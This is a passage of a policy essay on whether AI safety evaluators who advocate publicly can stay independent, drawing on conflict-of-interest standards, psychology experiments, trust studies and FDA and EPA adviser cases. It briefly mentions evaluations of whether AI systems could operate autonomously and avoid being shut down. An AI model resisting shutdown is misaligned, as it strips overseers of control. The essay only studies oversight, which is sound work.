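AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the competitor owned. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its evaluators in November 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

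Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The remaining objection is that evaluators may soften a report so that the company invites them back. Disclosure does little to prevent this, since nearly every evaluator needs future access. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind them achieved at most partial independence.

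None of the five objections is about evaluators' opinions, so a version of AEF-1 that resolved all five would still allow an evaluator to campaign for a ban on the models it tests.

### Proposals for licensed evaluators

Governments are starting to include independence requirements in law. Kalkar and colleagues report that from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual audits by outside auditors who are competent and "financially independent" of the companies. In September 2026, California passed a voluntary scheme that officially recognizes evaluators who show expertise, independence and documented methods. The Illinois wording apparently leaves auditors free to hold and express any opinion, but the officials who run California's scheme may have to decide whether an evaluator's opinions can count against its independence.

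In January 2026, a group of researchers proposed a more demanding system, with four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The lowest is a short audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. All four levels would require deep access to secret information. Outspoken auditors might find that access harder to get if companies can still choose who audits them.

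Charnock and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, is about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that month to admit such evaluators, and Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. The accountants' advocacy threat seems most relevant here. Accenture already had a business partnership to help other companies adopt Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial reason to speak well of them. The Forum's letter, published on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, said that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluation on the companies' terms will become normal, and mention early tensions over whether evaluators could publish their findings.

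One proposal would take the choice of evaluator away from the companies. A public or non-profit body would license evaluators. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose an evaluator for each job and pay it from the fund. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a friendlier one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* also calls for a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. A pooled fund would make it harder for a company to punish an evaluator for a critical speech by giving its next contract to somebody else.

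Kalkar and colleagues are unusual in also discussing what evaluators believe. They want neutrality to be an explicit professional requirement, but they think a neutral evaluator can still have values and views about AI. Evaluators must not let those views determine the findings in advance, which is close to the openness to persuasion that Justice Scalia described in *White*. They would record their questions and methods before testing, justify any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. They would not earn more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. Unlike the accountants' advocacy rules, these safeguards work against harshness as well as leniency.

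Kalkar and colleagues would also have lawmakers decide which risks require evaluation, to make what they call ideological capture less likely. Their proposal limits evaluators' official role but does not bar them from arguing in public about which risks lawmakers should choose.

They admit that this part of the problem is unsolved. They write that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are "harder to identify and contain", and they call for more research. One difficulty is that nobody has worked out how strong an opinion about AI must be before it disqualifies an evaluator.

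The paper is advocacy by people in the field. It argues that evaluation has concentrated too much on catastrophic risks and should pay more attention to everyday harms. Two of the four authors disclose in a footnote that they organise a project that measures how AI performs in everyday use. That project could benefit if policymakers agreed with the paper. Under the paper's definition, the two could still be neutral evaluators as long as they did not decide their findings in advance.

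## Does taking a public position close a mind?

Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators hold opinions about AI as long as they do not decide their findings in advance. Supporters of a ban on advocacy doubt that people can keep an open mind once they have spoken publicly. Justice Stevens made a similar argument about judges in *White*, but the majority was not convinced.

An outspoken evaluator may well be hard to persuade. Speaking may have hardened the evaluator's opinion, because people dislike contradicting themselves in front of others, or the opinion may have been just as firm before. A ban on speaking would keep evaluators more open-minded in the first case, but in the second it would hide their bias without reducing it. Observing outspoken people can't show which explanation is right, since people with firm opinions are probably more likely to speak. To find out, researchers have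 to choose at random who takes a public position, and several have done so, mostly with students.

### Experiments on commitment

For *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 New York students which of three lines matched a fourth. The task was easy, but in 24 of the 36 rounds each student was first led to believe that three other participants had all given the same wrong answer. Some students sat face to face with actors who gave these answers. Others sat behind a partition and saw the answers as lights that the researchers controlled. In the face-to-face setting, students who had written nothing down beforehand made an average of 7.08 errors by agreeing with the actors. Those who had first written their own answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter averaged 2.52.

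Behind the partitions, students averaged 5.92 errors if they wrote nothing, 3.90 if they wrote their answer on a pad and then erased it, and 1.38 if they signed it. Private commitment therefore reduced errors, and commitment that others could see reduced them further. Unsigned sheets reduced errors as much as signed ones, possibly because students thought somebody might read them.

Commitment made these students more accurate, because their own first answers were usually right and the group was wrong. An evaluator who has publicly called a model dangerous may likewise find it easier to resist a developer who wants a softer report. The experiment does not show whether students would have defended a wrong answer just as firmly.

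*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) examines how people think before and after they take a stand. The researchers asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to justify their opinions to another participant, and others were promised confidentiality. Everyone wrote down their thoughts, either before or after marking their opinions on a scale. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side scored 1, and someone who recognised competing considerations scored about 3.

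Among people who had not yet taken a stand, those who expected to face a listener of unknown views scored 2.05 for complexity of thinking, against 1.56 for those promised confidentiality. They seem to have been anticipating objections. Among people who had taken a stand, those who had to justify themselves scored between 1.32 and 1.47, against 1.64 for those promised confidentiality. Those facing a listener of unknown views scored 0.25 points below the confidential group, which is about three-quarters of a standard deviation because the scores varied so little. Taking a position in private did not noticeably simplify people's thinking.

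This experiment is the best evidence that public commitment hardens opinions. But it measured how people justified their opinions, and none of them received new evidence that might have changed their minds. It also found that people who thought about the issues before taking a stand moved towards a listener's views when they knew them. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one. An evaluator with no public position who knows what a minister or a developer wants to hear could drift in the same way.

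### Why people stick to what they said

People may stick to a position because others reward them for it. Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, told students that the letter "e" appeared the same number of times in two texts, then asked them to estimate the number for each. In one version, other participants acted as employers and chose one of two students for a further task. The employers saw only the gap between each student's two estimates, and 75 per cent picked the student with the smaller gap. The average gap was 17.3 for students who knew about the employers and 53.8 for students who had no employers.

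Without employers, the more consistent students were also more accurate. With employers, that connection disappeared, presumably because the poor estimators had learned to look consistent too. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), the published version, also concludes that people act consistently because others value it. Donors and followers may admire an evaluator for holding a consistent position on AI risk, but that consistency is not proof of skill.

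In another of their experiments, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl and earned more the closer they came to the true number, 3,000. About half first gave the experimenter an initial estimate. Everyone then learned that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615. Most of the students who had already given an estimate could have improved it by moving it towards that number, but many hardly changed it. Their final answers were on average 512 peas further from the truth than those of students who had not given an initial estimate.

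The sample was small, but Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, again found that writing down a first estimate made final answers less accurate. They attribute this mainly to an internal desire for consistency, which suggests that people can become attached to a first view even without an audience. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) argue that even a tentative leaning distorts how people interpret later information. If they are right, an evaluator who forms a first impression of a model and keeps quiet about it is still at risk of misinterpreting later evidence.

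Falk and Zimmermann add that consistency impresses people only while circumstances stay the same. This should help AI evaluators, because a new model gives them a respectable reason to change their minds.

### Experts hired by one side

An employer may influence an expert's judgment as much as the expert's own past statements do. In American courts, psychologists who testify for the prosecution tend to rate offenders as more dangerous than those who testify for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that real cases cannot show why, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. The same selection problem makes it hard to tell whether speaking publicly changes how evaluators judge.

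In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by deceiving their participants. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations.

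According to the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the effect was stronger on a checklist that requires subjective judgments, such as whether an offender is "superficially charming". On a more objective instrument, the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders. Not every expert was biased, and Murrie thought that most people in the field try to be objective. But the experiment made some of them "less objective than they thought", he said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

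These experts had made no public statement about the offenders and, because they were assigned at random, had no reason to favour either side except the belief that it had hired them. A rule against advocacy would therefore not have prevented their bias. The experiments do not prove that money is a bigger danger than opinion. The largest effect on the forensic experts was only slightly bigger than the effect of accountability in the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, and the two studies measured quite different things.

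### From students to AI evaluators

None of these experiments involved AI evaluators, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Some evaluators are probably under more pressure to stick to their position than the students, who had committed to an estimate of the number of peas only a few minutes earlier. An evaluator may have defended an opinion about AI for ten years and made friends and a career through it.

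On the other hand, evaluators have colleagues who check their work, and they can repeat a test that gives a surprising result. Spending more time on the result also helps. *Sticky Models* (Grass, Schirmer and Siemers, 2025) found that people's early explanations of some data persisted only among those who spent less time revising an explanation than forming it. An evaluator who spends weeks on an unexpected result should be less likely to dismiss it than one who skims the report.

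Most of the laboratory subjects also committed themselves on the exact question they later had to answer, whereas policy advocates usually commit themselves to something broader, such as tighter regulation. The closest evidence on broader commitments is Falk and Zimmermann's survey of 95 students about a murderer. Of the students asked only about the case, 92 per cent approved of imprisoning the murderer for life. Of those first asked whether everybody deserves a second chance, just over half said yes, and 68 per cent approved of the life sentence.

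A general statement can therefore influence a particular judgment, at least on a moral question. It would probably have less influence on a count of the steps a model completes in a simulated cyberattack. The forensic results suggest that the risk is greater where evaluators use discretion, such as when deciding how hard to push a model or how to describe a borderline result. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that poor evidence makes experts more likely to favour the side that hired them. AI testing is a young science, so its evidence is often incomplete.

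A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of testers to publish an opinion about AI regulation, then have all the testers rate the same records of a model's behaviour and compare the two halves' ratings.

### Leaving less room for opinion

Evaluators can also limit how much an opinion affects a result, whether or not they have expressed it. Kalkar and colleagues propose one method, pre-registration, which means recording the questions and methods before running a test. The UK institute hopes eventually to set its thresholds for dangerous results before testing too.

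Pre-registration is a commitment to a method rather than an answer. Even committing to an answer can help people change their minds if the test then gives a clear result. In one series of experiments, people who predicted their performance on a verbal task beforehand changed their opinion of their own ability more than people who reported a prediction afterwards. The early predictions were further from the actual results, so people had more to correct. The students who estimated the peas were shown only other people's average guess, not an actual result.

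In blind scoring, the grader does not know whose result they are grading. This could have prevented the bias that Murrie and colleagues found, since experts cannot favour the side that hired them if they do not know which side that was. Graders could score AI models' answers with the models' names removed, although a model's style might reveal its identity. Experts who probe a model by hand for weeks will usually know which model it is.

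A fair score can still end up in a slanted report. In 2014 Caroline Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts who assess sex offenders. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, the experts' choices about how to report and interpret scores also seemed to reflect the side they worked for. Publishing the data lets critics redo the analysis, but AI evaluators often have to withhold company secrets and dangerous details. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system, which would make it harder for evaluators to turn one bad result into a verdict on a company.

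These methods do little about the choice of what to test, since even a perfectly blind, pre-registered test can ignore a more likely harm.

### When opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree choose a study's questions and methods together and agree in advance what each side predicts. For example, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested rival theories about which political groups are worst at changing their beliefs in response to evidence. They pre-registered two studies with 6,181 participants in total and found the answer depended on how they asked the question.

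Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results favoured the other side. Most still thought the work was better than their usual research, and they recommended neutral arbiters and detailed written agreements. One arbiter analysed the results without knowing which experimental condition they came from. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a project replied.

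Agreeing on a test can also have a drawback. According to *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction may lead researchers to peripheral questions. An AI company and its critics might similarly agree on a test that matters little to either.

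People who disagree about AI risk have tried this too. The project behind *adversarial-collab*, a public set of data and code from the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to read, debate and make forecasts. Half were "concerned" experts and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

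The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The debate did not cause all of the concerned group's fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4's release.

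Public commitment does not obviously explain this, because the institute published the forecasts under aliases and participants could have changed them without embarrassment. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well. They disagreed about more basic matters, such as how quickly the world usually changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. This fits the idea that public statements mostly reveal opinions people already hold. But the project did not compare people who had spoken publicly with people who had not, and some participants may have been right not to change their minds.

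The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best they found was a future result from METR, then called ARC Evals, on whether AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down, yet they expected it to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Evaluators who all come from the same circle may therefore be slow to change their minds, even if none of them speaks in public.

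## Does advocacy cost evaluators public trust?

An evaluator who campaigns for a policy could lose the public's trust even while keeping an open mind. Supporters of limits on advocacy often assume this will happen. Studies, mostly of climate scientists and elected judges, have found that some kinds of public statement damage trust far more than others.

### Scientists who urge a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a post from his Facebook page. In the mildest version, Wilson only reported a scientific finding. In others he discussed the pros and cons of different policies, called for action in general terms or backed a specific measure. One of the researchers describes the experiment in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing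 the public's trust*, published in The Conversation.

Five of the six versions did not harm the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a call to build more nuclear power plants. Wilson's call to limit emissions from coal plants was just as specific and did not harm his credibility, so people did not seem to object to a policy just because it was specific. They may have disliked nuclear power, or wondered why a climate scientist was recommending it. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared scientists who only gave information with scientists who proposed uncontroversial or controversial solutions. Proposing a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some cases and lowered it in one.

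These results are encouraging for outspoken evaluators, but Wilson was a stranger who had written one post, while an AI evaluator may campaign for years and become known for it. Wilson also never condemned a company, so the experiment gives little guidance on statements like the one that called Anthropic unsafe. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

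Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 900 people in Germany and the United States for *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*. A co-author reported in Scientific American that 70 per cent of the Germans and 74 per cent of the Americans supported climate scientists who advocated specific policies. Most respondents also thought scientists should be more politically engaged. But the survey asked about advocacy in general, and respondents may have been imagining policies they liked. They could still lose trust in a scientist who recommends one they dislike, such as building a nuclear plant.

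*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey, questioned 71,922 people. In most countries, most people trusted scientists, and about half the respondents overall wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy. Trust varied with political orientation, among other things. The researchers cautioned that distrust among even a small minority could affect whether policymakers use scientific evidence. This is a particular problem for AI evaluators, because that minority might include the head of a company they test or of the committee that sets their budget.

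### Scientists who take a party's side

Partisan activity seems to be riskier. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Floyd Zhang later ran an online experiment, with 4,260 responses, that told randomly chosen participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it rated *Nature* as less well informed about science and more biased on contentious issues, and they became less likely to read health information from the journal (Zhang, *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*).

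Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin report in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* that Trump supporters' trust in American scientists also fell, but considerably less than their trust in Nature. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. News of the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates, so Nature lost readers' trust without measurably helping the candidate it supported.

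Other researchers studied several journals' endorsements of Biden and also found that trust in science fell, especially among conservatives. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* adds that people's stated willingness to follow health advice, such as wearing a mask, fell along with their trust. If an AI testing body endorsed a candidate, supporters of the other side might similarly start to ignore its warnings about dangerous models.

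Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express political views. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg found a good deal of political expression in the Twitter posts of 98,000 scientists. They then asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academic profiles with different political affiliations. Politically neutral scientists got the highest credibility ratings. The more strongly a scientist's posts leaned left or right, the less credible people found both the scientist and the research, and the less they wanted to read it. The effect was largest among people with the opposite politics.

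A neutral profile shows only that a scientist has not posted about politics. A rule that kept AI evaluators quiet would therefore probably make them look more credible, whether or not it made them fairer.

Policy advocacy therefore looks safer than partisan activity, but the comparison is rough. Kotcher tested responses to a single unknown scientist in 2014, while Zhang tested responses to a famous journal's intervention in a bitter presidential election. Policy advocacy can also become partisan. A call for mandatory safety tests may sound non-partisan until one party puts the idea in its manifesto, after which a tester who says the same thing could lose the other party's trust.

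### Judges with opinions and judges with donors

After the Supreme Court ruled in *White* that judicial candidates could announce their views, many lawyers expected the public to lose faith in elected judges. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had voted with the majority, later expressed doubts about the decision (*Protecting free speech of state judicial candidates has not hurt court legitimacy*, Washington University in St. Louis, 2007).

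*Challenges to the Impartiality of State Supreme Courts* (Gibson, 2008) reports a survey experiment in Kentucky, which elects its judges. Respondents heard short stories about a candidate, with details that varied at random. In some stories, a sitting judge accepted donations from groups that regularly brought cases before his court, and in others he turned the money down (The Monkey Cage, 2008). The stories also varied in whether the candidate attacked his opponent or took positions on policy. Donations damaged the court's legitimacy most, attack advertisements damaged it less, and policy statements did not damage it. Donations and attacks also damaged the state legislature's legitimacy, so respondents were not holding judges to a special standard.

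In a second study, *Campaigning for the Bench*, Gibson (2008) asked 1,034 Kentuckians to imagine a judge about to decide an abortion case. Respondents said whether the judge could still be fair after doing each of three things during the last election campaign. The table gives the percentage who said yes, overall and by how respondents felt about abortion-rights activists.

| What the judge did | Everyone | Dislike the activists | Neutral | Like the activists |
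|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said the constitution gives women the right to abortions | 55.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 71.1 |
| Promised to change Kentucky's abortion law | 36.5 | 35.0 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| Accepted donations from groups seeking to change that law | 31.6 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 34.1 |

A small majority of the people who disliked the activists still thought a judge with the opposite opinion could be fair. But people who shared the judge's opinion were much less troubled by it. The gap was about 20 percentage points, which an average for the whole public does not show. Promises and donations put off most people on both sides of the abortion debate.

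Gibson did not ask about a judge who had said nothing, so some of the people in these figures who doubted the outspoken judge might have doubted any judge. His experiment in the first study is better evidence that stating opinions does little harm, because it compared candidates who took positions with candidates who did not.

The two studies also differ on promises, which did no harm in the first study but did in the second. Gibson attributes this to the promises in the second study being more explicit and says they may have suggested a deal with an interest group. In another part of that study, 70.6 per cent of respondents thought it inappropriate for a candidate for the state's highest court to promise a particular policy, and 62.3 per cent thought the same of a candidate for the state senate. People objected much more when they disagreed with the promise, but 54.5 per cent still objected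 to a judicial candidate who promised what they wanted.

Tone mattered too. Gibson played each respondent one of three real attack advertisements from the 2006 judicial elections. Two criticised the opponent's record on crime, and more than half of those who heard either one found it appropriate. The third called the opponent "confused" and ended by asking whether he was a judge or "just another politician". Only 17.2 per cent of those who heard it found it appropriate.

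Kentuckians' opinions of judges are an imperfect guide to public opinion of AI evaluators, but an evaluator who says in general that frontier models are dangerous resembles the judge who stated an opinion about the constitution. One who promises to fail a company's next model resembles the judge who promised to change the law, and one who takes a developer's money resembles the judge with donors. If the public reacts to evaluators the same way, METR's critics were wise to focus on its funding and friendships. An evaluator's donors could also make its opinions look worse, since people may suspect the donors are paying for them.

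### Trust after recusal

Recusal is supposed to reassure the public as well as protect the parties. In *Campaign Support, Conflicts of Interest, and Judicial Impartiality*, Gibson and Caldeira (2009) tested whether it reassures the public. They based their experiment on a real dispute in West Virginia, where the head of a coal company spent more than $3 million to help elect a judge. The judge later refused to step aside from the company's case and voted in its favour.

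In early 2009, interviewers read each person in a representative sample of West Virginians one of 24 versions of a story about a judge and an insurance company. When the judge had accepted the company's donations and then took part in its case, 33.7 per cent of respondents thought he could be fair. When he had accepted the donations but stepped aside, the figure was 48.6 per cent, so recusal helped but left about half unconvinced. By comparison, 66.4 per cent trusted a judge who had turned the donations down, averaged over the versions in which he heard the case and those in which he did not.

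About half of the respondents who heard that the judge had refused a donation were still fairly sure he had a conflict of interest. Whether the sum was large enough to affect the election made little difference. An AI evaluator that refuses a developer's money may therefore still have to explain why the developer offered it, and a small grant may look nearly as bad as a large one.

The experiment may understate the benefits of recusal. Respondents were asked whether the judge could be a fair judge for West Virginia in general, and stepping aside from one case gives people little reason to trust him in the next. They might have had more confidence in the ruling his colleagues made without him. When an AI tester with a conflict stays out of an evaluation, readers mainly need to trust the report, and they may do so even if they don't trust the tester.

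The judge's conflict was also financial, so the experiment does not show how far recusal restores trust in someone who has only expressed an opinion. Judging by the Kentucky results, expressing an opinion may reduce trust less than a financial conflict does. But an opinion is also harder to address through recusal, because a tester who withdraws from one company's evaluation still holds it while evaluating the others.

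Existing loyalty to an institution can soften the effect of a conflict of interest. Gibson and Caldeira measured respondents' support for the state's highest court and scored their views of its fairness and legitimacy from 0 to 1. Accepting donations lowered the score by about 0.26 among the court's weakest supporters. Among its strongest supporters, the drop was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Gibson and Caldeira compare this loyalty to a reservoir of goodwill that a court builds over many years. AI evaluators are new and few people have heard of them, so they probably have much less goodwill to draw on when one of their staff says something unwise.

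### Surveys about AI oversight

Pollsters have mostly asked people which kind of organisation should oversee AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about seven in ten Americans said independent experts should test the safety of AI systems. Fewer chose the government, and fewer still chose the companies that build the systems. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

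Independent evaluators therefore start with an advantage over both regulators and developers. But neither result shows whether people only want testers whom no company pays or also want testers who have not taken sides. The Kentucky results suggest that money would bother them more, but this may not hold for AI evaluators. Kentuckians know roughly what a judge does, while most people have only a vague idea of what an AI evaluator does. Someone who first learns of a testing body from a news story about its director's political views might judge it more harshly.

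### Companies and legislators

From day to day, evaluators also need the trust of the organisations they judge more than they need the public's. A developer that considers the US centre's staff hostile can stop cooperating, however popular the staff are with the public. None of these experiments measured trust among the organisations being judged. The 135 journalists who rated scientists' profiles for Alabrese and colleagues were the closest to a professional audience.

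Companies' actions are better evidence of whether they trust an evaluator than their statements, because a company has good reason to call its toughest examiner biased. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to take the UK institute's tests seriously despite its mild policy opinions, since they publish vulnerabilities it finds. If a developer withdrew access after a tester gave a speech, but kept working with equally critical testers who had given none, that would be good evidence that advocacy had reduced the developer's trust.

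Legislators decide whether a testing body has a budget and legal powers, so a few hostile ones in the right positions can do more harm than millions of mildly suspicious voters. Average trust could stay high while a body lost all support from one party, as the reaction of Trump supporters to Nature's endorsement suggests. The US centre seems to have avoided this so far, though the evidence here comes from only two members of Congress. Budd, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, both wanted the centre's findings made public even though Christiano, its head of AI safety, was well known for worrying about catastrophe.

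## What is lost when outspoken experts are excluded?

Limits on advocacy might protect an evaluator's reputation, but an organisation that turns away everyone who has taken a public position has fewer qualified people to choose from. Those who remain may lean to one side, because people on the other side may have spoken out more often. Researchers who may want such a job also have a reason to keep quiet years before they apply. If the organisation instead requires its staff to keep quiet, voters and legislators hear less from some of the people who know most.

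Most of the evidence on these losses comes from American agencies that excluded scientific advisers over financial ties, so it shows only indirectly what would happen if an agency excluded people for their opinions.

### Drug advisers with company ties

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, and drug companies often want to hire the same experts. In the early 1990s, a committee of the Institute of Medicine worried that the FDA's rules on financial conflicts might be depriving the agency of essential expertise without doing much for the integrity of its decisions. However, the FDA could grant a waiver to an adviser with a conflict.

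*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) compared 32 advisers who had received conflict-of-interest waivers with 92 who had not. It scored each adviser's expertise from 0 to 1 by averaging measures of years of experience, years of clinical work, number of publications, and how often other researchers cited those publications. Advisers with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31, a gap equivalent to about 260 extra publications or nearly 14 more years of experience. Among the advisers with waivers, expertise had no clear relationship to the size of the financial interest, so the FDA could probably have excluded those with the most money at stake without disproportionately losing its most expert advisers.

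The score measures seniority and output, not knowledge of the drug under discussion. The researchers also left out intellectual conflicts, which they called "difficult to quantify or analyze". Outspoken AI experts may likewise be more accomplished than quiet ones, since journalists and legislators tend to seek out well-known people, but this study can't show that.

Ackerley and colleagues then looked for replacements for 17 of the advisers with waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates with strong publication records, and 30 of them had stated in published papers that they had no financial conflicts. In theory, these 30 could have filled the places in every field except pharmacology. But the same kind of search found financial ties for only 11 of the 17 advisers already known to have them, so some of the 30 probably had undisclosed ties. The researchers did not ask any of the candidates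 whether they would serve.

In a study that the FDA commissioned and partly carried out by doing some of the search for experts itself, researchers concluded that the agency's ability to create panels without conflicts was "speculative". Six consumer, medical and science groups reanalysed the data and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified experts without conflicts, according to Drug Store News (2007). The FDA had an interest in defending its waivers, and some of the groups had long campaigned against them. On this evidence, a determined search would probably have found more replacements than the FDA was using, but not always in the right specialism.

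The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, came to a similar view. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* notes that the FDA and industry wanted the same leading experts, but that the FDA relied heavily on word of mouth and might have recruited more easily by searching more widely. Congress had meanwhile tightened the rules with a 2007 law. According to the FDA, the law bars advisers from meetings that could affect their financial interests unless they receive a waiver because the committee needs their expertise, and it caps the number of waivers.

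### Would the advice have changed?

If excluding people does not change a committee's advice, it is harder to argue either that they were doing harm or that the committee needed their votes. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined votes on particular drugs at 76 FDA committee meetings between 2001 and 2004. Excluding advisers with ties to the drug's maker or a competitor would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have changed the outcome at any of the 76.

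This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing advisers' votes afterwards does not remove the influence their arguments may have had on the meeting. Lurie and colleagues also describe a 2005 meeting, outside their sample, about three painkillers. Advisers who had been paid by the drugs' makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 per cent for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

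Exclusion can also leave a committee without a skill it needs. When the FDA asked one committee about the cardiovascular risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. An AI testing team could have the same problem if it excluded its only specialist in biological weapons for signing an open letter, even if the rest of the team were highly skilled.

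### The ban on grant holders at the EPA

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA, barred anyone currently receiving an EPA research grant from its 22 advisory committees. He wanted members to be independent of the agency. Previously, grant holders could serve as long as they stayed out of matters related to their own grants. The new rule exempted state, tribal and local governments that received grants, but not universities.

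Pruitt's ban applied the same rule to everyone, but it affected academics much more than company scientists. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) explains that academics depend on grants, whereas companies pay for their own scientists' research. The ban therefore excluded many scientists for taking money from the regulator but none for taking money from regulated companies.

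Academics soon became less common on two of the main committees. According to GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees*, their share of the Science Advisory Board fell from 77 to 50 per cent between January 2017 and March 2018. On the smaller Board of Scientific Counselors, it fell from 65 to 20 per cent, or from 11 members to three, while the number of industry members rose from one to three. The academic share of both boards had barely changed after the previous presidential transition, in 2009.

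The grant ban may not have caused all of this. Some members had reached the end of their permitted terms, and the EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut the academic share of the Science Advisory Board because it considered a board with 77 per cent academics unbalanced. The figures show how fast an agency can change the make-up of its advisers, but they do not isolate the effect of the ban.

Scientists and campaign groups challenged the ban in court, and in February 2020 a federal judge in New York, Denise Cote, ruled that the EPA had given no good reason for it. She found no evidence in the EPA's records that grants had biased anyone's advice. The agency had not cited a single biased recommendation by a grant holder, according to the ruling as quoted in DTN's *EPA Science Board Directive Defeated* (2020). In April the D.C. Circuit also ruled against the EPA in a separate case, *Physicians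 for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*. In the court's opinion, Judge David Tatel (2020) faulted the agency for never considering that it might be excluding the best-qualified candidates, even though the EPA had judged these same scientists good enough to win competitive grants.

Neither court held that such a ban is always unlawful. Tatel did not decide whether the EPA's pool of experts had shrunk, and said the agency could exclude people it used to accept if it explained why. The EPA (2020) decided not to appeal, and accepted that a new blanket ban would need a formal ethics regulation agreed with the Office of Government Ethics. The victory also came too late to restore the old committees. Cote (2020) struck down the ban in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, but noted that the EPA did not have to reopen the membership of any existing committee.

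An American agency that barred outspoken experts from advising it on AI would probably have to answer the same questions about evidence of bias and lost expertise. Its ban would be harsher than Pruitt's in one respect, because scientists barred over grants become eligible again when the grants end, while experts barred over public statements can't undo having made them.

### A small and mobile workforce

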